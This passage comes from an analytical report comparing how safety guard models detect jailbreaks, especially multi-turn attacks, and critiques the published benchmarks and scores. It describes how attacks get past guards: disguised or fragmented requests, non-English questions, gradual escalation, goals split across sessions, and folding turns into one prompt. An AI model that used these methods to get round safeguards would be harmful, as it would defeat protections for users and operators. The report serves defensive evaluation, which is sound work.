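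The developers' original scores are mainly of historical interest. Each model did better on its developer's own test set than on ToxicChat. Inan and colleagues reported that Llama Guard 1 had an AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall) of 0.945 on Meta's own requests and 0.626 on ToxicChat. ShieldGemma 9B's AUPRC was 0.894 on Google's requests and 0.782 on ToxicChat. WildGuard's F1 was 88.9% on the test set built by its developers, Rao and colleagues, and 70.8% on ToxicChat. A developer's test set usually shares its policy and style with the training data, so the ToxicChat scores are probably a better guide to performance on other data.

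Rao and colleagues also scored the guards separately on plain requests and single-message jailbreaks. Llama Guard 1's F1 was 70.5% on plain requests and 32.6% on jailbreaks, Llama Guard 2's was 85.6% and 46.1%, and WildGuard's was 91.7% and 85.5%. Disguising a request can thus defeat a guard without any earlier turns. WildGuard had an advantage because it was trained on jailbreaks made by the same method.

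WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%, while Llama Guard 2 cut it only to 53.1%. The same experiment included 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The system refused one of them (0.4%) with WildGuard and two (0.8%) with Llama Guard 2. Both guards caused very few refusals of harmless prompts, so a stricter threshold does not explain WildGuard's lead.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares newer versions on the same public test sets. The table gives average F1 scores over seven English sets of requests and seven of replies. The Qwen averages were calculated for this report from the published scores, using one mode throughout.

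| Model | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9% | 67.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.4% | 62.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 86.3% | 82.4% |

The Qwen team reports its own average for requests as 90.0% because it used whichever mode scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right labels. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard's lead over WildGuard on requests is only about half a point. Its lead on replies is larger and does not depend on the choice of mode.

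These tables give no false positive rates. Two of the seven request sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them.

### The 2026 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English samples from four public datasets. They evaluated only prompts and ranked the models by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. Qwen3Guard 4B had the highest recall, at 83.97%. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe samples and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 75%.

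The table breaks recall down by dataset. The benchmark does not include false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its recall, precision and sample counts. For example, Qwen3Guard flagged about 36,400 of the 43,393 unsafe samples. Its precision was 68.79%, so it flagged about 53,000 samples in total. About 16,500 of those were false alarms, which is 46% of the 35,938 safe samples.

| Model | All | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | False positive rate (calculated) |
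|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 55% | 46% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 38% | 65% | 82% | 89% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 22% | 63% | 92% | 93% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 20% | 36% | 81% | 83% | 7% |

Much of the difference in recall comes from differences in strictness. The table shows Qwen3Guard in strict mode. In loose mode, its recall falls to 46.75% and its false positive rate to about 7%. At about the same false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard has 25% recall, so Qwen3Guard's lead over it shrinks from 59 points to 22. Qwen3Guard in loose mode still does better than ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on both measures.

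The overall figures mostly reflect performance on web text. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets from the web, supplies all the safe samples and 73% of the unsafe ones. Harsh and colleagues labelled a snippet unsafe if Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, scored it above 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain requests for prohibited help, together supply only 257 samples. Llama Guard 4 flagged more than 90% of those, so its overall recall of 33% is a poor estimate of how often it flags a direct harmful request.

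Moving the cutoff for the labels changes the results considerably, even though the guards' answers stay the same. Llama Guard 4's recall is 25% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 50% with a cutoff of 0.7. Qwen3Guard's precision rises to 96.5% when the cutoff is 0.3, so nearly nine in ten of its false alarms were snippets with scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of these are probably unpleasant texts on which reasonable labellers would disagree. The leading models rank the same at every cutoff that Harsh and colleagues tried, but their recall varies too much to quote without the labelling rule.

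Some labels may also depend on text that the guards did not receive. The RealToxicityPrompts score averages the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation, and Rao and colleagues describe the human labels in BeaverTails as judgments of replies. Harsh and colleagues evaluated only prompts, so a mild question with a harmful answer could count as a miss.

A guard model's score also depends on which harms its policy covers. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent content but only 12% of profanity and 19% of harassment. Its standard policy has no category for profanity or general insults, and Inan and colleagues trained the first version to answer "safe" when a message violates only a category that the policy leaves out. If Meta kept this approach, many of the misses are correct answers under Llama Guard's rules. Harsh and colleagues instead suggest that the model relies on keywords and misses implicit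 harm. That explanation does not fit profanity well, since swear words are among the easiest things to find by keyword.

Harsh and colleagues also removed requests about cybercrime, illegal goods, weapons and financial crime, which they classed as matters of security or privacy rather than safety. They would probably have excluded the fraudulent bank email too. Such requests are common aims of jailbreaks, so the benchmark is more informative about toxic language than about the requests an attacker would spread over several turns.

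### ServiceNow's comparison

ServiceNow compared several of the same families, but not WildGuard, when it tested AprielGuard. The safety part of its test has 44,699 samples from 11 public datasets, some of them single requests and others requests with a reply. The attack part has 18,073 samples from 10 datasets, most of them single prompts. ServiceNow was testing its own model against competitors, but unlike the other developers, it reports false positive rates.

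| Model | Safety: recall | Safety: false positive rate | Attacks: recall | Attacks: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52% | 7% | 24% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68% | 5% | 37% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 6% | 48% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 87% | 9% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94% | 18% | 41% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86% | 14% | 44% | 1% |
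| AprielGuard 8B, without reasoning | 89% | 11% | 92% | 11% |

On the safety part, AprielGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode perform about equally, because AprielGuard's recall is two points higher but so is its false positive rate. AprielGuard's large lead on attacks is harder to interpret because ServiceNow counts an attempt to manipulate the chatbot as an attack even if the goal is harmless, such as getting it to ignore its instructions and say hello. AprielGuard was trained to flag such attempts, whereas Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were trained to flag harmful content. A low score in the attack columns can therefore mean that a guard correctly labeled messages as harmless.

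Recall is much lower in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues than in ServiceNow's test, at 25% versus 86% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 33% versus 67% for Llama Guard 4. The tests used different samples, and gpt-oss-safeguard also received a different policy in each. A looser threshold can't explain Llama Guard 4's higher recall in ServiceNow's test, because the model's false positive rate is also lower there.

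Scores reported on the same dataset may come from different tests. On SafeRLHF, a set of requests with replies, Llama Guard 4's F1 is 42.5% in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and 88% in ServiceNow's results. The Qwen team generally followed the setup of Rao and colleagues, who sampled requests that had both a safe and an unsafe reply. ServiceNow used 16,266 samples and does not explain how it selected them.

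### Ordinary misses in multi-turn tests

Some attacks that a guard misses in a conversation would also get past it as single messages. Suppose 100 conversations each end with an explicit harmful request, and a guard flags 50 of them. If it flags 67% of such requests when they arrive alone, it would have missed about 33 of the 100 anyway, so only the other 17 misses would point to a problem with multiple turns.

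The size of that remainder depends on the baseline. In ServiceNow's test, Llama Guard 4 caught 97% of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests but 44% of those in Aya Redteaming, which covers eight languages. With SimpleSafetyTests as the baseline, 47 of the 50 misses would look specific to conversations, while with Aya Redteaming the guard would seem to do better on conversations than on single messages. An average from a public benchmark is therefore a poor baseline, and evaluators need to test the same guard on the same harmful requests, both as single messages and in conversations.

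Wording can also confuse the comparison. Multi-turn attacks often disguise requests as fiction or role play, and Llama Guard 2's F1 was almost 40 points lower on disguised single messages than on plain ones. Comparing plain single requests with disguised conversations therefore mixes the effect of the disguise with that of the extra turns.

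## The published multi-turn test sets

Measuring how extra turns affect a guard model's performance requires labelled conversations, including some harmless ones. Most published multi-turn sets come from research on attacking chatbots. Their labels record that an attack worked or what harm it was meant to cause, which often differs from what a guard model is supposed to output.

### What the sets contain

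Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is a set of attacks written by experienced red teamers, people who attack systems to test them. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired them for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Most of the targets were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with added defences against jailbreaks. For most harmful goals, each red teamer had up to 30 minutes. A human reviewer and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. The set contains 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation.

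Every conversation in MHJ is a successful attack. Before releasing the set, Li, Han and colleagues removed all of the chatbots' replies and many of the conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each attack has a label for its main tactic, from direct requests to gradual escalation. A single recall figure for MHJ therefore mixes attacks that a guard could catch from one message with attacks it could catch only by reading the earlier messages too. The red teamers faced no guard model and had no reason to word their messages to get past one, so recall on MHJ may overstate how well a guard would do against someone who knows it is there.

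Without the replies, an evaluator who wants full transcripts has to send the user messages to a new target model. A later message may then refer to something the new model never wrote, or continue as if the model had agreed when it refused. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for the MHJ attacks on four target models, ranging from 67.0% on Llama 3 70B to 88.5% on GPT-4o mini. Many of the new replies are therefore harmless, and an evaluator who tests reply screening on MHJ has to label them.

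SafeMTData comes from ActorAttack, an automated method in which a language model writes the attacker's messages. Ha and colleagues used its 600 attack conversations but misleadingly attributed them to advanced red teamers. With the target model's replies, the conversations average about 5,300 tokens, which exceeds the 4,096-token sequence length used to train Llama Guard 1 and WildGuard. A low score from either model on full transcripts could therefore partly reflect their length.

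*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a chatbot notices harm when the last question refers back to something earlier. The researchers took 100 prompts from each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails. GPT-4 expanded each prompt into a three-turn dialogue that ends with the harmful question, and the researchers intervened by hand when GPT-4's safety training interfered. In their example, the final question mentions only "a person with this condition", and the earlier turns establish that the condition is schizophrenia. A guard that reads only the final question can't tell which condition is meant, but it may still be able to tell that the user wants insults. When the researchers checked 50 dialogues, they found three in which the final question had changed in meaning or become less aggressive than the original, so a few CoSafe labels are probably wrong.

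*SafeDialBench* (2025) is a benchmark of how well chatbots identify unsafe content, handle it and stay consistent. Several language models generated its dialogues, with human annotation and expert review. Its ratings are for the chatbot's replies, so testing a guard on the same dialogues requires separate labels for what the guard should flag.

The table compares the three sets of attacks.

| Set | Who wrote the user messages | Size | Replies | Harmless conversations | What the label describes |
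|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | Human red teamers | 537 conversations, 5.4 user messages on average | Removed | None | The conversation, as a successful attack with one main tactic |
| SafeMTData attacks | A language model | 600 conversations | Generated in each run | None | The harmful goal of the conversation |
| CoSafe | GPT-4, with manual changes | 1,400 conversations of three turns | Written by GPT-4, except the last | None | The harm category of the final question |

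### Conversations generated during the test

Crescendo and X-Teaming are procedures that generate new conversations each time they run. According to *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), Crescendo escalates gradually, guided by a fixed set of hand-written examples. X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents to plan the attack, improve it and check the result. Both write each message after receiving the target model's last reply, so the conversations are more coherent than replayed ones. An evaluator can also include the guard model and let the attacking program react when the guard blocks a message, which is impossible with a fixed transcript.

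However, results from these procedures are harder to compare. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them, including these two, on 159 harmful goals. The ranking changed substantially with the number of turns, retries and attack plans each procedure was allowed. It also changed with the judge, the model that decides whether a reply is harmful. Two evaluators who each test a guard "on Crescendo" may therefore be using quite different conversations. To compare two guards fairly, an evaluator can run both on the same saved transcripts, or use the same target model, attacking model, limits and judge for both.

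### How labels distort detection figures

The three sets in the table contain only attacks, so evaluators can use them to measure recall but not the false positive rate. Evaluators can add harmless chats from elsewhere, but these may differ from the attacks in topic, length or style, and a guard could then tell them apart without recognising any harm.

Recall depends on whether the label applies to a message or to the whole conversation. Suppose only the last message of each MHJ conversation is openly harmful, and a guard flags exactly those 537 messages. Its recall is 100% if the evaluator counts conversations, but 18% if the evaluator labels all 2,912 messages harmful because they belong to attacks. Flagging innocent opening messages would raise the second score but annoy ordinary users. Counting messages would also give long conversations more weight than short ones.

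If a test set labels only the final message harmful, a guard that recognises an attack at the third of five turns is counted as raising a false alarm, although the operator would want to stop the attack then. Evaluators can avoid this by recording the turn at which the attack begins and reporting how soon afterwards the guard flags it. They also need to run the guard in the same way on harmless conversations of similar length.

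In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out a more basic flaw in one release of 1,800 conversations based on CoSafe. The positives are gradual attacks with three user turns and the negatives are direct attacks with one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Because the negatives are also attacks, an operator would want a guard to flag both groups, but a guard that gave both equally high scores would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

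To remove the difference in length, Mishra and colleagues combined 750 of the gradual attacks with 222 real chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by chatbot users, all with exactly three user turns. This is a much fairer test, but the two groups still differ in who wrote them. Mishra and colleagues call the attacks human-authored, whereas Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4 expanded them from single prompts. A detector could therefore score higher by recognising GPT-4's style.

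Mishra and colleagues also built CRA-Bench, a set of 600 attacks and 600 harmless conversations on matching topics. Every conversation has eight turns, and a label marks where each attack starts. Despite the matching topics, the set contains unintended clues. In one group, the attacks collect details about fictional people, while the harmless conversations are about historical figures such as Marie Curie. One of the detectors they tested relied partly on names and places, which were more common in the harmless conversations. Its AUROC for this group was 0.16, far worse than chance.

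The first version of CRA-Bench also reused a small set of sentences, one of them 200 times. When Mishra and colleagues had a language model paraphrase these sentences, the AUROC of one detector they had trained fell from 0.993 to 0.829. Part of the detector's original score evidently came from recognising the repeated wording.

### Do the attacks depend on history?

Researchers disagree about how often multi-turn attacks would work equally well as single messages.

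Li, Han and colleagues found that 91.6% of the successful attacks they collected on HarmBench goals took more than one turn. This doesn't establish that the extra turns were necessary, because the red teamers could use as many as they liked. The human attackers also beat a combination of six automated single-message attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on three defences, but that comparison changes both the number of turns and whether a person or a program is attacking. Li, Han and colleagues suggest limiting people to a single turn as future work.

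The 2025 paper *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* presents a sceptical view. One reason for scepticism is that a conversation gives the attacker several attempts, which raises the chance of success even if the earlier messages contribute nothing.

Ha and colleagues tested whether the back-and-forth is necessary by folding all the user messages of a conversation into one prompt, in three formats, and leaving out the replies. They counted an attack as successful if the final reply scored at least 0.25 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. They emphasise gains of up to 17.5 points over the original conversations. That figure, for GPT-4o on MHJ, compares the best of three folded attempts with a single run of the original, so it partly measures the benefit of extra attempts.

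Comparing each format separately with the original is fairer. Three formats and four target models give 12 comparisons per test set.

| Test set | Folded version succeeded more often | Tie | Original succeeded more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| SafeMTData | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| CoSafe | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Folding therefore preserves most of the attacks' effect and often increases it, but the result depends on how harmful a reply must be to count. When Ha and colleagues counted only replies with the maximum score, the folded version succeeded less often than the original in 10 of the 12 comparisons on MHJ. For GPT-4o mini, the success rate fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The original conversations were also at a disadvantage, because the red teamers had written their messages in response to other models' replies, while a live attacker could have adapted to the replies of the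 model being tested.

Ha and colleagues also conclude that some tactics rely on several turns, such as telling the model to continue after it has refused, but their counts are too small to support this. When the 18 conversations with that tactic were folded into a single turn, one went from a high harm score to zero, and two went from zero to a high score.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 45 multi-turn attack methods and classifies them by how the attacker organises a harmful intent. An attacker can escalate within a dialogue, revise the strategy along the way, explore several related conversations at once, or split the goal across separate sessions. Many methods combine these. The type of attack determines how much text a guard needs. A full transcript may be enough to reveal escalation, but a goal split across sessions can stay hidden unless the operator links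 them.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also tested whether the way a conversation is organised matters, apart from its length and the number of queries. In one experiment, they compared a direct request, up to ten rephrased attempts at the same request, and a conversation that escalates from safe, related topics. Against GPT-4o, the success rates were 12%, 18% and 71%. Across four target models, rephrasing raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points over the direct request, while escalation beat rephrasing by 35 to 59 points. This is good evidence against the idea that these attacks work only because they allow more attempts. It leaves open whether the gradual escalation matters or whether any harmless, related conversation would have the same effect.

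Their other experiment comes closer to answering this. Before each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker asked a series of milder questions. The number of turns was fixed, but the questions either became steadily more harmful, stayed at a low level of harm, or came from all harm levels in mixed order. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target model | Steadily rising | Low throughout | Mixed order |
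|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues report that the rising order was strongest on every model, but it tied for first place on three of the seven. On Qwen2, it beat mild questions alone by only two requests out of 50. Llama 3 is the clearest case for gradual escalation, because the rising order succeeded far more often there than either a mixed order or mild questions alone. On the Vicuna models, the mixed order was much less effective, but mild questions alone worked as well as rising ones. Perhaps an openly harmful question early on made those models more likely to refuse. The order of the messages clearly matters for some models, but a steady increase isn't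 always necessary.

These findings are compatible with those of Ha and colleagues, because the two groups changed different things. Ha and colleagues kept the user's messages and their order, but removed the replies and the breaks between turns. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the turns, but changed the content or order of the messages. An attack could work because its messages are well organised, and still work when someone pastes them into one prompt as a list. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to test each attack in order and shuffled, both as separate turns and as a single prompt, with the same number of attempts for each of the four versions.

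Yu and colleagues used another kind of control for CoSafe, comparing each dialogue with the single prompt it came from. With the dialogues, the share of harmful replies rose for three of five target models, most sharply for Llama 2, from 14.5% to 39.4%. It fell slightly for Mistral and from 34.9% to 11% for Llama 3, so extra context can also help a model recognise a harmful request. The widely quoted "attack success rate" of 56% for Llama 2 on CoSafe is the drop in GPT-4's harmlessness ratings between the single prompts and the dialogues, so it isn't comparable with the success rates above.

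These experiments measure how target models respond, and a guard may respond differently to the same change. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 66.1% of the original MHJ conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded prompts, depending on the format. With a single attempt, folding therefore made the attacks easier for this guard to catch, even though it often made them more effective against the target models. Folding got more attacks past the guard only when the attacker could try all three formats, which raised the figure to 71.0%, yet Ha and colleagues present it as a better way to get past guards. They included no harmless prompts in this test, so the false positive rate is unknown.

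## Detection when each message is judged alone

A guard model uses the least compute when it receives only the latest message, or the latest request with its reply. In tests similar to this setup, guards miss most multi-turn attacks, but the missing history explains only part of the failure.

### The same guards on single messages and conversations

In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues tested the same guards against seven single-message attacks and two multi-turn ones. They report the pass guardrail rate (PGR), the proportion of jailbreak attempts that the guard lets through as safe. When the guard screens requests, this equals 100% minus its recall on malicious requests. The table gives these rates with Llama 3 8B as the target model.

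| Attack | How it works | Passed by Llama Guard 1 | Passed by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | Jailbreaks already in circulation among users | 56.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | Adds an optimised string of characters | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| TAP | An attacking model refines its prompt | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Varies human-written templates | 68.0% | 0.0% |
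| DrAttack | Splits a request into fragments within one message | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| MultiJail | Asks harmful questions in Bengali | 95.2% | 79.7% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn, with fixed user messages | 96.7% | 75.7% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn, adapts to the system | 100.0% | 98.0% |

WildGuard stopped nearly all the in-the-wild prompts but only about a quarter of the ActorAttack conversations and 2% of the X-Teaming ones. Llama Guard stopped far fewer of the in-the-wild prompts and almost no multi-turn attacks. The test used the first version of Llama Guard, so these results are a poor guide to Llama Guard 3 or 4.

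The topics of the requests can't explain the gap, because six of the nine attacks, including X-Teaming, start from the same 100 harmful goals. WildGuard also stopped at least 94% of TAP and LLM-Fuzzer attacks, even though both methods are adaptive, as X-Teaming is.

Single-turn attacks can also get past WildGuard. It missed a larger share of the Bengali questions than of the ActorAttack conversations, and it missed half of the DrAttack prompts. Its trouble with conversations may be part of a broader weakness on text unlike its training examples.

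Wang and colleagues do not explain how they turned the messages of an ActorAttack conversation into input for the guards. In their second set of results, where the target is Vicuna 13B, an older chatbot, the pass rates for ActorAttack are again exactly 96.7% and 75.7%. The two target models would have written different replies, so the guards' input evidently contained only the user's messages. Wang and colleagues could have submitted each message separately, all of them joined together, or only the last one.

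The false positive rates come from single prompts rather than conversations. On 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which are harmless but written to look harmful, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when screening requests and less than 5% when screening replies. If the defence with the fewest false alarms had none, the scaled scores that Wang and colleagues publish imply rates of about 12% for requests and 2% for replies with WildGuard, and about 5% and 1% with Llama Guard.

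### Reply screening in the same experiment

For reply screening, the pass rate is instead the share of attempts in which the target model gives a harmful reply and the guard misses it. A refusal by the target model therefore lowers the rate even if the guard does nothing, and in the published tables the rate always equals the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues still rank both kinds of screening by this measure, which makes reply screening look more effective than it is.

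Comparing attack success with and without the guard is fairer. Of 600 ActorAttack attempts against Llama 3 8B, 136 (22.7%) succeeded without a guard, 134 (22.3%) with Llama Guard screening the replies, and 89 (14.8%) with WildGuard. Llama Guard thus stopped two of the 136 attacks that would have worked, and WildGuard stopped 47, or about 35%. An attack counts as successful only if GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gives the reply the maximum harm score of 5, so these are the clearest cases of harm.

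X-Teaming attacks succeeded 91% of the time without a guard, 96% with Llama Guard and 95% with WildGuard. The increase is probably due to chance, since a guard that only blocks replies is very unlikely to help an attacker. X-Teaming generates new conversations in every run and there were only 100 goals, so success rates can vary between runs.

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that "session-level" guardrails, which they define as those that consider the whole conversation, are highly vulnerable to advanced multi-turn attacks. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The three guards they put in this class are Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner (which writes out its reasoning before it gives a label), each screening replies. In the experiment, they differ from the request-screening versions by reading the request and the reply together. WildGuard's prompt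 has one slot for each, so this is probably closer to judging a single exchange than a session. The conclusion also rests on attack success staying above 10% on ActorAttack, but GuardReasoner's figure was 10.7%, less than half the rate without a guard.

### Recall close to zero

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much lower figures in *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*. They built G-Guard, a detector that represents a conversation as a graph linking each message to the people, things and topics it mentions. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on conversations they generated with ActorAttack, giving both guards only the user's messages.

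| Source of the original questions | Recall, Llama Guard 3 8B | Recall, WildGuard | Recall, G-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 96% |

These figures depend on what counts as harmful, and Huang, Huang and colleagues do not say who labelled the messages or by what rule. They expanded 600 single questions written by GPT-4o into 3,000 "multi-turn questions", an average of five each. G-Guard classifies the current query, which suggests that each item is one message and may have inherited its label from the original question. If so, the innocent opening messages of an attack would also count as harmful.

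The paper's example begins by asking what the Yahoo data breach was and when it happened. If all five messages in a conversation were labelled harmful but only the last was openly harmful, a guard that judged each message correctly on its own would have a recall of 20%.

The labels can't be the whole explanation, since 0% is well below 20%. But even the last message in the example is mild. It asks for more detail on how attackers typically gain access to email accounts in such breaches, a question a security student might also ask. ChatGPT-4o's built-in safeguards caught only 1% to 7% of the harmful items. Many of these messages probably contain too little evidence of harm for any system to detect if it reads them one at a time.

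WildGuard flagged only 1% of the harmful questions written by GPT-4o and none of the harmless ones (1% recall, 100% precision). A lower threshold might have revealed some ability to separate the two groups, but confirming this would require an AUROC or results at several thresholds. The HarmBench part seems to contain no harmless items, because every system's accuracy equals its recall.

WildGuard flagged 24.3% of the ActorAttack attempts in the test by Wang and colleagues, compared with at most 2% here. Counting conversations instead of messages could explain some of the difference. If WildGuard flagged 2% of messages independently, it would flag at least one message in about 10% of five-message conversations. The rest could come from the choice of harmful goals or a longer input in their test.

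G-Guard's high scores are weak evidence that the guards' misses were avoidable. G-Guard looks up the most similar question in a database of labelled examples, which Huang, Huang and colleagues drew from the same three sources as the test conversations. They do not report removing from the database the questions they had expanded into those conversations. Without the lookup, G-Guard's accuracy on JailbreakBench was 53%, compared with 50% for labelling everything safe. Its precision and recall on that benchmark imply a false positive rate of about two thirds without the lookup and about a quarter with it.

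### ShieldGemma and other reply filters

There is especially little evidence on how ShieldGemma performs on multi-turn conversations. Wang and colleagues include it in their classification of guardrails but do not test it, and the G-Guard comparison omits it. One of the few results comes from *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026), a study of chatbots that help users manipulate someone in a personal relationship.

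Tan and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 five-turn conversations. In half of them, the user is trying to manipulate another person, for example by building a lonely person's trust before asking for money. In the other half, the user is a possible victim who wants advice. The researchers let each target model answer all five messages, then ran ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard over the finished transcripts one turn at a time. They replaced any turn that a guard labelled unsafe with a fixed refusal. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the resulting conversation still contained harmful help.

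| Target model | No guard | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 46.9% | 45.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 44.0% | 42.3% | 39.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.4% | 36.8% | 36.0% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.4% | 36.5% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Average | 41.2% | 40.2% | 38.8% | 26.8% |

The percentages cover all 1,000 conversations, so a target model that helped every manipulator and harmed no victim would score 50%. Llama Guard removed about a third of the harmful conversations. ShieldGemma made almost no difference. On Qwen2.5 the harmful rate rose slightly with ShieldGemma, which must be noise in the judging because a refusal can't add harmful help.

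Tan and colleagues do not report the versions, sizes, thresholds or exact inputs of the three guards, or say whether Qwen3Guard ran in strict or loose mode. Many of ShieldGemma's "safe" labels may have been correct under its own rules, because the four kinds of harm that Google reports for it do not include emotional manipulation.

Tan and colleagues' system, HRGuard, reduced the harmful share to between 0% and 4.8% on these four target models. It adds up evidence of manipulation over the conversation, giving older evidence less weight, and the researchers present this memory as an advantage over guards that judge single turns. Their results cast doubt on whether memory explains HRGuard's performance. A version that used only the current turn's score intervened in as many conversations as the full system. A manipulator's turn typically scored 13 to 15, and a score of 5 was enough to trigger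 an intervention. When HRGuard intervened, it did so on average before the second turn ended.

The harm in this benchmark therefore tends to be visible early, at least to a judge set up to look for the right signs. HRGuard also had other advantages. It used GPT-4o-mini to check for specific signs of manipulation, with the transcript as context, and it had information on which users were victims and left their conversations alone. It also ended a conversation after the first intervention, whereas the other guards replaced only the flagged turns, so one missed reply could leave the conversation harmful.

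The choice of judge also has a large effect. The harmful share for Llama 3.2 3B without a guard dropped from 37.4% to 4.5% when Qwen2.5 7B was the judge. Two people labelled a sample of 160 items, and they and GPT-4o-mini mostly agreed on which were harmless but seldom on which were harmful. Careful readers would dispute whether some of the content the guards missed was harmful.

No false positive rate is available for the three guards. But the share of conversations containing protective advice fell by at most about two percentage points with any of them, which suggests that they rarely blocked useful replies to victims.

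### Conversations with images

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 4 on 330 conversations that combine text and images. The model flagged the user's side in 13 of the 170 conversations where that side was unsafe (7.65%), and the chatbot's side in 22 of the 129 where that side was unsafe (17.05%). Its precision and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged none of the 160 safe user sides and five of the 201 safe chatbot sides (2.5%).

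Huang, Peng and colleagues don't say how much of each conversation Llama Guard 4 received, only that they reformatted the data to match each tool's input. Llama Guard 4 accepts transcripts with several images, so it may have had the full history. Even then, its standard instruction is to judge only the last message, while the labels in this test cover everything that one side wrote. The user labels also assume that every user in an attack conversation is unsafe.

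The same study includes a rough baseline for single messages. Llama Guard 4 detected fewer than half of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, with recall of 48% on the text-only part and between 36% and 49% on the parts with images. Its recall on conversations was far lower still, but the harmful content differs between the tests, so the size of the drop is only a rough indication of the effect of extra turns.

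General-purpose models did better on the same conversations. GPT-5-mini detected 61% of the cases where the user's side was unsafe and 64% of those where the chatbot's side was unsafe, with at most one false positive for either side. The conversations evidently contained signs of harm that a model could detect when given the dialogue and a suitable list of harms. However, most of the safe conversations came from an ordinary collection of chats about images, which makes false positives easy to avoid.

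*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is another benchmark of conversations with images, and is a different set from SafeMTData. The only released guard it tests is LLaVAGuard, so it has no results for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard. Zhu and colleagues describe LLaVAGuard as trained on single questions and answers, and they found that it worked only partially in conversations. They measured its effect on the target models' replies rather than its recall.

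Their results for target models do show that an attack can work in few turns. They turned each of 2,000 harmful questions into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 15% of the single questions, 36% of the two-turn conversations, 47% of the four-turn ones and 51% of the eight-turn ones.

### Is it enough to screen replies?

A jailbreak succeeds only if the target model produces something harmful, so a guard that reads every reply should get a chance to stop the attack, however well the attacker disguises the requests. For this reason, Wang and colleagues call reply screening a crucial last line of defence.

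A successful attack, by definition, produces harmful content somewhere in the replies, but testing is needed to show whether the guard recognises it. The Vicuna results are useful for this because Vicuna refuses less often than Llama 3, so the guard has more harmful replies to catch. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No guard | WildGuard screening requests | WildGuard screening replies |
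|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 47.4% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
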